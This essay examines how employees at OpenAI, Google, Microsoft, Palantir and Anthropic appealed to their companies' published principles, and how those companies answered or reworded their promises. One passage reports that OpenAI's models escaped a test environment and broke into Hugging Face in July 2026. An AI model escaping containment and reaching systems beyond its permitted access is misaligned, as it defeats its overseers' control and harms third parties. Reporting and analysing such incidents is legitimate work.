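The officials responsible for protecting OpenAI's purpose examined the restructuring and let it proceed. Their decision counts against the claim that the final version clearly threatened that purpose, but it doesn't support the December 2024 plan, which they never accepted.

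### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He claimed breach of charitable trust, saying that OpenAI had taken his donations for a charitable purpose and then abandoned it, and unjust enrichment, saying that its leaders had unfairly profited as a result. He had given $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), though The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* put the figure at about $44 million and dated the donations to 2015–2017.

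OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, so it can't have been one of the promises that persuaded him to donate. At most, it could show how OpenAI understood its purpose soon after he donated.

OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published before the trial, accused him of quoting selectively and pointed to his 2017 remarks about moving from a nonprofit to some form of corporation. Sam Altman rejected the accusation that he had tried to steal a charity, saying it was "difficult to even wrap my head around that framing". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that he testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money.

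On 7 May the jury heard from Rosie Campbell, from a former director who had voted to fire Altman and from an expert on nonprofit governance. All three suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

None of this affected the result. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They did not get past the first question on the verdict form, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed both claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support the jury's finding, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

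OpenAI won the case, but the court did not decide whether the company had kept its founding promises or what legal weight the Charter has. According to The Decoder (2026), Musk said the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, and that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult.

### How much the former employees achieved

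The attorneys general had the most direct influence on the restructuring. OpenAI needed them not to object, and some of its funding depended on finishing by the end of 2025. SoftBank, for example, could withdraw $10 billion of a $30 billion investment if OpenAI missed that deadline. A long court fight with either state could therefore have been very expensive for OpenAI even if it won.

Delaware's attorney general had filed her own brief in Musk's case before former employees tried to file theirs, so she didn't need them to alert her to the issue. California had the coalition's petition before it received *Not for Private Gain*. OpenAI told Bonta that its board had decided to keep nonprofit control after consulting civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. It didn't credit former employees, but a company would have little reason to encourage them by doing so.

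Musk may have unintentionally affected the outcome. In February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights, which could help it resist a hostile takeover. So two months before the former employees' brief, OpenAI already had a reason unrelated to the Charter to preserve some form of nonprofit control.

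The former employees probably had more influence on the details. They and their allies had explained that choosing a company's directors is legally different from controlling the company, and the final terms partly addressed this by putting the mission first in safety decisions. They had also made the stop-and-assist clause a test of the restructuring in both the brief and the open letter. The attorneys general then required the PBC to adopt the Charter. This concession most closely matches what the former employees asked for, but that doesn't prove they caused it. Any lawyer investigating OpenAI's purpose would have found the Charter quickly, and neither office has said where the idea came from.

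Former employees also gave the campaign credibility that Musk could not, because they had worked under the promises they described. Markov wrote on X that the brief had "nothing to do with Elon Musk and everything to do with the public interest". In November, the organisers thanked the people who signed their letter, the coalition of nonprofits, former employees and the staff of both attorneys general.

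Unlike the Google staff who opposed Maven, OpenAI's former employees could not threaten to resign. They succeeded as far as they did because they could take their evidence to officials whose cooperation OpenAI needed. Without the former employees, the attorneys general would probably still have insisted on some kind of nonprofit control, but might have paid less attention to the Charter.

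## Appeals to published values at Microsoft, Palantir and Anthropic

Microsoft employees first quoted the company's AI principles against a military contract in October 2018, four months after Google published its own AI principles. Over the next seven years they also cited Microsoft's mission and its human rights statement. When management cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025, it cited the company's terms of service instead. Former employees of Palantir, the data analysis company, cited its code of conduct. By contrast, news reports of two prominent resignations in 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, do not quote any appeal to a company text.

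### Microsoft's letters of 2018 and 2019

In October 2018 Microsoft bid for JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract that Google had just stopped pursuing. An anonymous group of employees published a letter on Medium asking the company not to bid. They cited *The Future Computed*, in which Microsoft had recently set out its principles for AI, and wrote that executives were "on track to betray these principles in exchange for short-term profits", as CRN's *Employees To Microsoft* reported. They also argued that under Microsoft's guidelines its internal AI ethics committee should review the contract.

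Microsoft's principles said that AI should be fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent and accountable. These values were so general that a military cloud could arguably satisfy all of them. The employees seem to have noticed this, because they asked what the principles meant for "the violent application of powerful A.I. technology", according to Gizmodo's *Employees Protest Microsoft Bid for Huge Military Contract*. Google's staff, by contrast, had a written exclusion on weapons to argue about.

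The letter appeared hours after the deadline for bids and did not show how many people supported it. Microsoft replied that it could not verify the letter was authentic, but Medium confirmed to The Hill that Microsoft employees had written it (*Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*). Management had little reason to fear a group of unknown size that had not threatened to leave.

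Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave a fuller answer two weeks later in *Technology and the US military* (2018). He wrote that the people who defend the country should have its best technology, that civilian authorities control the military, and that a company that leaves this market has less influence over the rules for new weapons. Staff who objected could look for work on another team. Smith did not discuss whether JEDI met the AI principles. But he told employees plainly what Microsoft would do, which made it harder to claim later that the company had misled them. Microsoft won the JEDI contract in 2019, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021.

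In February 2019 another group of employees protested against a $479 million contract to adapt HoloLens, Microsoft's augmented reality headset, for American soldiers. BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract* printed their letter. This time the employees cited Microsoft's mission of empowering "every person and organization on the planet" instead of the AI principles, and argued that the mission implied empowering people to do good. This argument was weak, because the mission's wording also covers the US Army.

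The signatories had a stronger reply to Smith's offer of a transfer, which was that many engineers had worked on HoloLens before the army contract existed, believing that it would help architects or teach surgery. These engineers could not have changed teams to avoid a use nobody had told them about. The signatories asked Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons and commit to this in a published acceptable use policy. They also wanted an independent ethics board with power to enforce the policy, because staff could not see how the internal AI review worked.

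More than 50 people had signed the letter when BuzzFeed News published it. The total reached about 250, according to Ars Technica's *Nadella* (2019), or roughly 0.2% of a workforce of over 130,000. By comparison, about 5% of Alphabet's staff had signed against Maven. If all 250 had resigned and each had cost $500,000 to replace, the figure invented for earlier examples, Microsoft would have lost $125 million, about a quarter of the contract's value. Chief executive Satya Nadella said the company had made "a principled decision" not to withhold technology from institutions elected in democracies, and had been open about it. He could say so because Smith had published that position four months earlier. Microsoft kept the contract, which Business Today's *'Farewell and Free Palestine': Vaniya Agrawal's resignation letter accuses Microsoft of complicity* (2025) later valued at $22 billion.

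### The campaign over Israel's use of Azure

No Azure for Apartheid, a group of Microsoft workers named after the company's cloud platform, wanted Microsoft to end all its contracts with the Israeli military and government. In its petition *Microsoft*, the group also demanded an independent audit of whether those ties complied with the company's Global Human Rights Statement, and pointed out that Microsoft had withdrawn from apartheid South Africa in 1986. More than 1,000 employees had signed an earlier petition for a ceasefire in Gaza. The audit was a well-chosen demand because employees could make it without first proving a breach from records only management could see.

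The campaign and the press coverage overlapped during 2025.

| Date | Press | Staff | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The Associated Press reports that Israel's military used AI models from Microsoft and OpenAI to help select bombing targets | Five protest at a meeting with Nadella | Removes the five from the meeting |
| April | – | Protesters disrupt an anniversary event | Dismisses protesters |
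| 15 May | – | – | Announces that a first review found no breach of its terms |
| 6 August | The Guardian reports mass surveillance of Palestinian phone calls | – | – |
| 15 August | – | – | Announces a second review |
| Late August | – | Protesters occupy part of the campus, then Smith's office | Fires four people |
| 25 September | – | – | Announces that it has cut off some services |

Microsoft employees did get an answer that referred to the company's published values. After the Associated Press report, more than a dozen employees asked on an internal forum whether Microsoft was violating its stated principles on human rights and harmful uses of AI (Biesecker, 2025, *Microsoft hit with worker protest*). Microsoft (2025) said it began its first review because employees and the public had raised concerns about such reports. It interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm and concluded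 that it had kept its human rights commitments. It also admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in other providers' clouds, so its finding of "no evidence" covered only part of what worried staff.

The Guardian then reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store and analyse millions of Palestinians' phone calls a day. Microsoft called these allegations "additional and precise" and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The investigators examined Microsoft's financial records, documents and messages, but not the customer's data. They found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

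Smith told staff on 25 September that Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. In his *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he justified the decision by saying that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and that its standard terms forbid such use. He also thanked The Guardian, whose outside sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

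The Guardian's report was the most direct cause of Microsoft's second review. Microsoft announced the review before protesters occupied the campus or Smith's office, so those occupations could not have caused it. Employees had been raising the issue for more than a year, and the first review had left the contracts unchanged. The Associated Press had also published a damaging investigation in February, but The Guardian described a particular use that Microsoft said its terms prohibited.

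Staff pressure may still have made Microsoft more willing to act. Smith opened his message by acknowledging that many employees cared about the topic, and a company has an obvious reason to credit a newspaper instead of people who have just occupied its president's office. Press and staff influence also partly overlapped, since the Associated Press had used internal Microsoft data and documents, which someone with access presumably supplied. Microsoft may also have worried about legal risk. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported a belief that the ministry's use of European servers exposed the company to legal and regulatory risks in Europe.

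### The dismissals and the new reporting channel

Microsoft fired the two organisers of the October 2024 protest at its headquarters. OPB (2025) reported that after the April 2025 protest at Microsoft's anniversary event, the company accused one employee of making "hostile, unprovoked, and highly inappropriate accusations" against Mustafa Suleyman, its head of AI. Another protester, Vaniya Agrawal, had given two weeks' notice, and Microsoft ended her employment at once. Business Today noted that Microsoft's human rights statement prohibits retaliation against employees who raise ethical concerns.

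Microsoft responded that it had punished conduct, not opinions. It said it offered many ways to be heard and asked only that people not disrupt its business. TechCentral's *'No Azure for Apartheid' sparks tensions inside Microsoft* reported that the company fired two people in August over the sit-in at Smith's office, for "serious breaches of company policies and our code of conduct". It also fired two who had joined encampments at headquarters, saying the demonstrations had "created significant safety concerns", according to Dawn. Some employees who supported Israel had said that pro-Palestinian colleagues made them feel unsafe.

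Within a month of those dismissals, Microsoft confirmed part of the surveillance story. That doesn't make the dismissals wrongful, since employees may not occupy an office even if they are right about a customer, but it does suggest that the approved channels had not worked well. Microsoft soon added another. In a November message published by GeekWire, Smith announced Trusted Technology Review, a section of the company's reporting portal where staff can report possible breaches of its policies on developing and deploying technology, anonymously if they wish. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, a dedicated team follows up the reports and can send them to others for action.

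This gives employees formal standing to raise concerns on a subject much closer to their complaints than workplace misconduct. It is less than the HoloLens signatories wanted, because the reviewers work for Microsoft and staff must point to a possible breach of existing policy. Employees who think Microsoft should have no contracts with any army still have to persuade management.

Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 and promised stronger checks before signing contracts related to national security, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Shareholders had rejected a proposal for an assessment of its human rights checks the previous December. The campaigners called the investigation a sham, according to *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft 'sham' investigation* (HG, 2026). They had won much less than they had demanded, since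 Microsoft still supplied the ministry with software, cloud services and AI translation. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure* criticized the company for not disclosing which services it had stopped and which remained.

### Palantir's former employees

In May 2025 thirteen former Palantir employees published a letter condemning the company's work for the Trump administration. Weeks earlier, the immigration agency ICE had agreed to pay Palantir $30 million for "near real-time visibility" into migrants' movements. The signatories included engineers, managers and a former member of the privacy and civil liberties team. They wrote that Palantir's principles "have now been violated, and are rapidly being dismantled", according to Raw Story's *'Must resist': Ex-employees blast Trump-aligned firm amid 'increasingly violent rhetoric'*.

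The former Palantir workers said they had believed in the company's code of conduct when they joined. NPR's *Former Palantir workers condemn company’s work with Trump administration* (2025) summarises the relevant part as a commitment that Palantir's software should protect the vulnerable and that the company should develop AI responsibly. Another version of the report has "uphold democracy" in place of protecting the vulnerable. The difference affects the workers' argument because migrants facing deportation are vulnerable on most definitions, but management could reply that serving an elected government's immigration agency upholds democracy.

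Palantir's past conduct offered a stronger case for inconsistency. In 2020 it had declined to work with the part of ICE that carries out deportations because of the risk of "disproportionate immigration enforcement". The New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* used this refusal to argue that the company had sharply reversed itself, but the comptroller was writing on behalf of investors, not staff.

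Palantir made its fullest case in an April 2026 manifesto, arguing that American technology companies must build AI weapons and not give in to protesters, because the country's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates". Fortune (2026) read this as aimed directly at employee resistance, and noted that Palantir had taken on Maven after Google gave it up. The argument about adversaries is a serious one for weapons but has little bearing on tracking migrants inside the United States. The manifesto will probably also make it harder for employees to appeal to consistency in future, since people who join after reading it can't easily say that military work surprised them.

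The letter did not stop the ICE work. Its signatories had already left, so they could not threaten to resign, and Palantir depends more on a few large clients than on public opinion. Doubts persisted, and in a report that Fortune (2026) summarised the following April, a former employee said that Palantir's people had expected to prevent abuses but now "seem to be enabling them".

### Resignations and policy changes at Anthropic

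Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026. He wrote that it is hard to let values govern actions, which comes close to a charge of inconsistency. But he named no decision that had broken a company promise, and he warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises" that went well beyond AI (Northeast Herald, *'World in peril’: Anthropic Safeguards head Mrinank Sharma quits*, 2026).

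Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, accusing both of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives" (Harici, *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives*, 2026). He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value (*Scoop*, 2026). By then, his post had more than 115 million views. Coxon judged both companies by the same standard of responsibility, and quoting Anthropic's policies would have supported his case only against Anthropic.

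Anthropic did have a specific commitment that staff could have quoted. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules, it had promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up. It dropped that promise later in February 2026, after Sharma had left. It said that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussion of safety had made little progress at the federal level. It also argued that a company that pauses alone may let less careful competitors move ahead. In place of the pause, it promised to publish regular safety goals and risk reports.

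No widely reported staff letter used the policy's own terms to contest the change. Employees may have agreed with it or objected privately. They would have had trouble calling the change a breach, because the policy had always allowed Anthropic's board to amend it. That same month, management was refusing the Pentagon's terms for military use of Claude, which gave staff a reason to think management still took some of its published limits seriously.

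### Terms for customers and values for everyone

Microsoft's terms of service gave management a way to act without conceding the protesters' argument. A company that drops a contract because it conflicts with its values admits that it should not have signed it, whereas Smith could say that a customer had broken the rules. According to a reseller's copy of Microsoft's standard cloud agreement, the company can also suspend a service while a customer is violating the acceptable use policy.

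Terms of this kind prohibit misuse, so they give employees little help when the customer is doing what it paid for. The US Army wanted HoloLens to make soldiers more lethal and wrote that into the contract. ICE wanted Palantir to track migrants. Employees who object to such work have to rely on a value addressed to everyone, or on a moral argument alone.

Dissenters also have to prove different things depending on which of the two kinds of text they cite. The JEDI protesters knew who the customer was, but could not show that "accountable" or "inclusive" ruled it out. In the Azure dispute, mass surveillance of civilians was a fairly clear test, but the customer held the evidence and Microsoft had promised not to look at it. Management still had to do some interpretation, because Microsoft's published acceptable use policy includes phrases as broad as a ban on using services "to violate the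 rights of others".

A large enough customer can negotiate different terms. Microsoft bid for Project Nimbus and lost, reportedly because it would not accept all of Israel's demands. Google and Amazon won, and Globes reported a belief that they had agreed to protections that make it hard for them to cancel unilaterally. Microsoft could therefore enforce its standard terms against the ministry partly because it had lost the bigger contract. Intelligence sources quoted in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* said the Israeli unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud.

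## How Google and OpenAI changed their published promises

Google and OpenAI both published new principles after their staff began quoting the old ones. On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its 2018 AI Principles with a version without the Exclusions. On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published "Our principles" but left its Charter online, so its staff now have two statements that partly conflict.

### What Google removed

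*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported that Google had removed a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its website. This removed all four Exclusions. Google's *AI Principles* now contain some of the same words, but no longer as limits on what the company will do.

| Exclusion in 2018 | Closest wording in 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
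| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | Google develops AI where likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" | Google still weighs benefits against risks, but there is no ban |
| Weapons | None | The limit is gone |
| Surveillance that violates international norms | "Promoting privacy and security" | A general value replaces a specific commitment |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Oversight, due diligence and feedback to align with the same principles | A promise about process replaces the ban |

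Google's new wording on human rights looks so similar to the old that the change is easy to miss. The company now promises oversight and due diligence to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls this reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is a little harsh, since staff can still ask what due diligence Google did. But Google can answer by describing its process, and users' goals now count too, which in a military contract means the army's goals.

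Google made a firmer promise in the blog post announcing the change than in the principles themselves. It said it would focus on work consistent with international law and human rights, so a dissenter would do better to quote the post.

Google also dropped some promised protections for people whom an AI system records or judges. In 2018 it promised to design systems with opportunities for "feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal", and to offer "notice and consent" over the use of data. In 2025 it kept the promise of feedback and a general promise of privacy, but dropped appeal, notice and consent.

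### Google's reasons

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, signed the blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology with billions of users, and that the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, among others, had published common standards for it. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI. "We believe democracies should lead in AI development," they wrote, and said that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

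The point about general-purpose technology is weaker than it looks because the weapons exclusion depended on a technology's main purpose or use. It therefore covered few general-purpose models, and the promise became easier to keep as AI became more general. Common standards could replace Google's own list if they covered the same uses, but some of the strictest rules don't. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes, for example, that the European Union's AI Act restricts several kinds of surveillance but excludes military applications.

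The argument about democracies explains the change, because a company that wants to help democratic armies compete may have to build things that the Exclusions ruled out. But Hassabis and Manyika did not make that connection in their post or mention that Google had removed the Exclusions. When the news agency AFP asked about the missing promises, a Google spokesperson pointed to the same post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

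### How staff and senators responded

Some employees reacted with jokes on Memegen, Google's internal message board, according to a Business Insider report that Kastle FM reposted. One meme showed Sundar Pichai searching for how to become a weapons contractor. Another used a still from a comedy sketch about Nazi soldiers, with the line "Are we the baddies?" A few memes can't show what most employees thought.

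Management gave employees a fuller answer than it had given the press. Employees had submitted more than 190 questions for a staff meeting that also covered workforce diversity. At the meeting, chief legal officer Kent Walker said that "a lot has changed since 2018". HR Grapevine (2025) reports that he thought it was good for society that Google had a role in the conversations about these changes.

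No Tech For Apartheid, a campaign by tech workers and their supporters against Project Nimbus, objected that Google had taken back promises on weapons and surveillance that executives made to end a dispute with staff over Maven. That is a fair complaint about good faith, but employees had no agreement to enforce. If the promises had been in a union contract, Google would normally have had to bargain before changing them.

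On 19 February three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, sent Pichai seven questions and asked for written answers by 7 March. In the letter, which Senator Markey's office (2025) published, they asked why Google had removed the limits, whether it was developing anything that "could be considered a weapon", and how it would carry out the oversight it now promised.

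The senators' last question, the most useful one for staff, was whether Google would consult workers, experts and affected communities about any AI development that conflicted with the 2018 principles. If Google had agreed, employees would have gained a formal role in the process based on principles the company had just withdrawn. Google does not appear to have published a reply, and it was not obliged to answer a letter from three senators.

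### Whether Google's principles had changed

Within days of the announcement, Hassabis said, "Our values and our intent has not changed" (Axios, *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). In April, Perrigo (2025) asked him whether he had compromised, given Google's 2014 promise to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*). Hassabis said he didn't think so. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said, explaining that Google had always weighed benefits against harms and still had to respect international law and human rights.

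Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, challenged this in an internal channel, and many of his colleagues said they were disappointed. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner (2026) points out that Hassabis had announced the changes himself, and writes that "both statements cannot be true."

They could both be true if Hassabis meant only the weighing of benefits and harms, which is in both versions. But in 2018 Google ruled out any system built mainly to injure people, however great the benefits. Under the new version, a large enough benefit can justify one. Google kept a general value and deleted the specific commitments beside it. Most readers would call that a change of principles, as Google did when it announced the new text under the heading "Updating AI Principles".

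Hassabis told Axios that he personally still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision, although some countries were building them. According to Turner, DeepMind, Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean had all publicly pledged in 2018 not to take part in or support the development or use of such weapons. Google's new principles do not mention the pledge. Staff could still quote it, though it covered far less than the Exclusions.

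### One contract under three texts

Suppose a democracy's army asks Google for AI that finds vehicles and people in drone footage. Google would train the software on the army's own video, and analysts would check every result before passing it to commanders. This hypothetical contract resembles Maven.

People on either side can cite "Don't be evil" here, as they could over Project Maven, because the software might help the army kill people but might also prevent mistakes.

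Under the Exclusions, the two sides would argue about whether the software's principal purpose was to "directly facilitate injury". The dissenter can say that armies look for people in war zones mainly to attack them. Management can reply that the purpose is to understand the footage, and that the analyst's check makes any help with an attack indirect. The dissenter can add that Google promised notice, consent and appeal, which nobody filmed by a military drone receives, but management can answer that these were general aims in a text that expressly allowed military work. The dispute depends largely on what the analysts do with the results, which employees on the project may know.

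Under Google's 2025 text, a dissenting employee has to argue that the benefits don't substantially outweigh the risks, or that Google hasn't done its due diligence. International humanitarian law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm to civilians, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that current AI models are reliable enough for this. The employee can therefore ask how often the software mistakes civilians for combatants, but management can say that it has tested the software and that the results are secret.

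Google said in February 2025 that it would consider whether a customer needed custom work, and Hassabis told Perrigo that DeepMind planned to do such work in areas "like cyber defense and biosecurity". This gives the dissenter another argument against drone software trained on an army's own video, which is custom work in neither area. Management could answer that those areas were only examples, and that Google is also very good at recognising images.

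Now suppose an engineer discovers that the plan has changed and the software will send coordinates straight to the artillery, with no analyst involved.

| Text | An analyst checks every result | Coordinates go straight to the artillery |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't be evil" | Either side can claim the motto | The moral case is much stronger, but there is still no test |
| 2018 Exclusions | Arguable, because the check may make the help indirect | Management can hardly deny a breach |
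| 2025 text | Management weighs benefits against risks | The dissenter can cite the missing human oversight, but management decides what oversight is "appropriate" |

The engineer's discovery could settle the argument under the Exclusions, but under the 2025 text it adds to the risks, and management can find that the military benefit has grown as well. Amnesty International (2025) warned of a similar use, saying that Google could now sell products for drones that carry out "semi-automated signature strikes". In a signature strike, an army attacks people because of how they behave, without necessarily knowing who they are.

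### OpenAI's Charter and "Our principles"

OpenAI's new text has five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman signed it, and much of it is about products and infrastructure that hardly existed when OpenAI published the Charter.

| Subject | Charter (2018) | "Our principles" (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, with a definition of AGI | The same, without the definition |
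| Whom OpenAI serves | A "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity | No such duty, but a goal of giving as many people as possible "truly general AI" |
| Other AGI projects | The stop-and-assist clause | OpenAI expects to work with "other AGI efforts" at times |
| Power | Avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power" | Resist AI's potential to concentrate power "in the hands of the few" |
| Conflicts of interest | Minimise those that could compromise broad benefit | Nothing |
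| Changes to the text | Nothing | A promise to be open about when, how and why |

The passage about other AGI efforts comes closest to the Charter's stop-and-assist clause. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with those efforts, and with governments and international agencies, to solve serious safety or social problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the Charter in one way, because the other project need not share OpenAI's values or be close to AGI. But Altman wrote "we expect" rather than the Charter's "we commit", and he did not say that OpenAI would stop competing. He also gave no example of when such a period might begin, so an employee would find it hard to show that one had begun.

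OpenAI soon faced such a problem. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It slowed some training in August while it worked on new safeguards, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). An employee who thought the restart came too early could have quoted Altman's words about solving serious problems first. Management could have answered that it had solved them "sufficiently", the word Altman used.

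OpenAI's new principles omit the stop-and-assist clause, but the company left the Charter, which contains it, in place. Not For Private Gain treated the Charter as current in September, and OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn it since. Some readers thought that OpenAI had dropped the clause. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, wrote that the company would no longer step aside for a safer project.

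OpenAI isn't entirely free to change its published promises. In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed in October, OpenAI agreed that its public benefit corporation (PBC) would publish the Charter as a description of "the principles the PBC will use" to carry out its mission. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and a court in San Francisco would hear any dispute. Delaware's terms are slightly more direct. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment that the PBC will use the Charter's principles, not merely publish them.

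California's version may have a gap. OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice of changes to the mission in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, but not of changes to the Charter. The agreement also identifies the Charter by its web address, so OpenAI might argue that it could edit the page and still comply. The state could reply that it had agreed to the text as it stood in 2025.

OpenAI now relies on the newer text in public. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that "five core principles" guide its work, which are Altman's five. In November it moved further from the concern in the Charter about a race to AGI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Greg Brockman, presents commercial competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power. The two were still worried about safety, since they also call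 for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

When employees object to a decision at OpenAI, both they and management can now cite either the Charter or Altman's text. If staff quoted the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, management could reply that helping a single leading rival would put AI in fewer hands, contrary to Altman's principle of democratization. This argument is reasonable, and management could already have based it on the Charter's own promise about power. But OpenAI has published no rule on which text prevails. The Charter has the stronger legal position because two attorneys general obtained commitments about it, though employees can only report a breach to them. Altman's text has the advantage of describing what the company's leaders currently think.

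OpenAI could remove the uncertainty by stating how the texts fit together. Not For Private Gain again asked OpenAI for details of how it would apply the stop-and-assist clause, and also asked the company to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that it still stood by the clause.

The same group found a similar overlap in OpenAI's safety rules. In its voluntary Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to stopping further development of a model at certain critical levels of capability. In May 2026 it published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's transparency law and European rules. Not For Private Gain says the second document lacks that commitment, and thinks the omission casts serious doubt on it. A more charitable explanation is that a company facing fines will include only what it is sure it can do in a document that the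 state enforces. Either way, employees who rely on the stricter rules lack the legal support they would have for the narrower ones.

### Whether companies should reword their promises

Managers have good reasons to change a promise they no longer intend to keep. Leaving it in place misleads customers and job applicants, while changing it lets staff who dislike the new policy see it and then organise or leave. Rules can also go out of date. Hassabis told Perrigo that anyone can use open-source models such as DeepSeek and Llama "for anything", so Google's refusal denies armies less than it did in 2018. But armies that can download a good model also need Google less.

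The security argument is more persuasive. Hassabis said that the world had become "a much more dangerous place" and that nobody could assume democratic values would win. Someone who believes this can reasonably think that a ban on weapons was right in 2018 and wrong in 2025. However, Google removed much more than this argument justifies. The surveillance ban covered only surveillance that violated international norms, which a democracy shouldn't need. Google had never ruled out cyber defence, one of Hassabis's examples, and said in 2018 that it would keep working with militaries on cybersecurity. It could also have written Hassabis's opposition to lethal autonomous weapons into the new principles.

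Critics also objected to the timing. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) noted that Google acted shortly after President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, when EPIC believed AI needed more safeguards. A company's voluntary promises matter more when there are fewer legal requirements. Management could reply that voters had just chosen a government that wanted fewer rules, although that government had not asked Google to drop its own rules.

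Turner argues that leaders lose credibility when they pledge to oppose autonomous weapons and then stay while their company sells AI to the military without restrictions. "The next commitment they make is worth less," he writes. The same presumably applies to a company that withdraws a promise once it becomes inconvenient, and the loss of credibility affects its good promises as well as its bad ones. By 2026 Google staff were protesting against a Pentagon agreement, and Fortune (2026) cited the removal of the 2018 pledge as one of the shifts that had alarmed critics.

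How a company rewords its promises matters almost as much as what it removes. The argument from honesty works only if people can see the change, and Google left reporters to find the missing section. Altman promised openness about future changes but did not mention the Charter in the same text. Either company could have announced a month ahead which lines it was dropping or leaving out, with a reason for each. Employees would then have had a chance to argue for a narrower change while management could still make one, though managers might object that the notice would also give opponents time to organise a petition.

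## What dissenting staff relied on after the promises changed

In late April 2026, less than fifteen months after removing the Exclusions, Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks. Hundreds of employees asked Sundar Pichai to refuse, much as thousands had over Project Maven in 2018, but this time Google kept the contract. Staff could no longer quote a current company promise not to build weapons, so they turned to older pledges, their own proposals and eventually trade unions.

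### Google's classified agreement

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes press reports of a contract that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides agreed that the Pentagon should not use the system for mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. But Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its AI's safety settings and filters when the government asks.

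Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had assessed OpenAI's Pentagon contract, thought Google's terms were weaker. He told Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that OpenAI seemed to have a contractual guarantee against some kinds of domestic mass surveillance, and Google did not. He added that less of OpenAI's contract was public, so other clauses might undermine its guarantee.

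Staff would also find it hard to learn what the military did with Gemini. Management assured them that Google was providing "API access", which normally means that customers send requests to the company's own servers, where the company can check them. Turner thinks this description is misleading for classified work. He guesses that Google installs servers inside an isolated government system that sends nothing back. If he is right, no Google engineer could discover a misuse or prove that it broke a promise.

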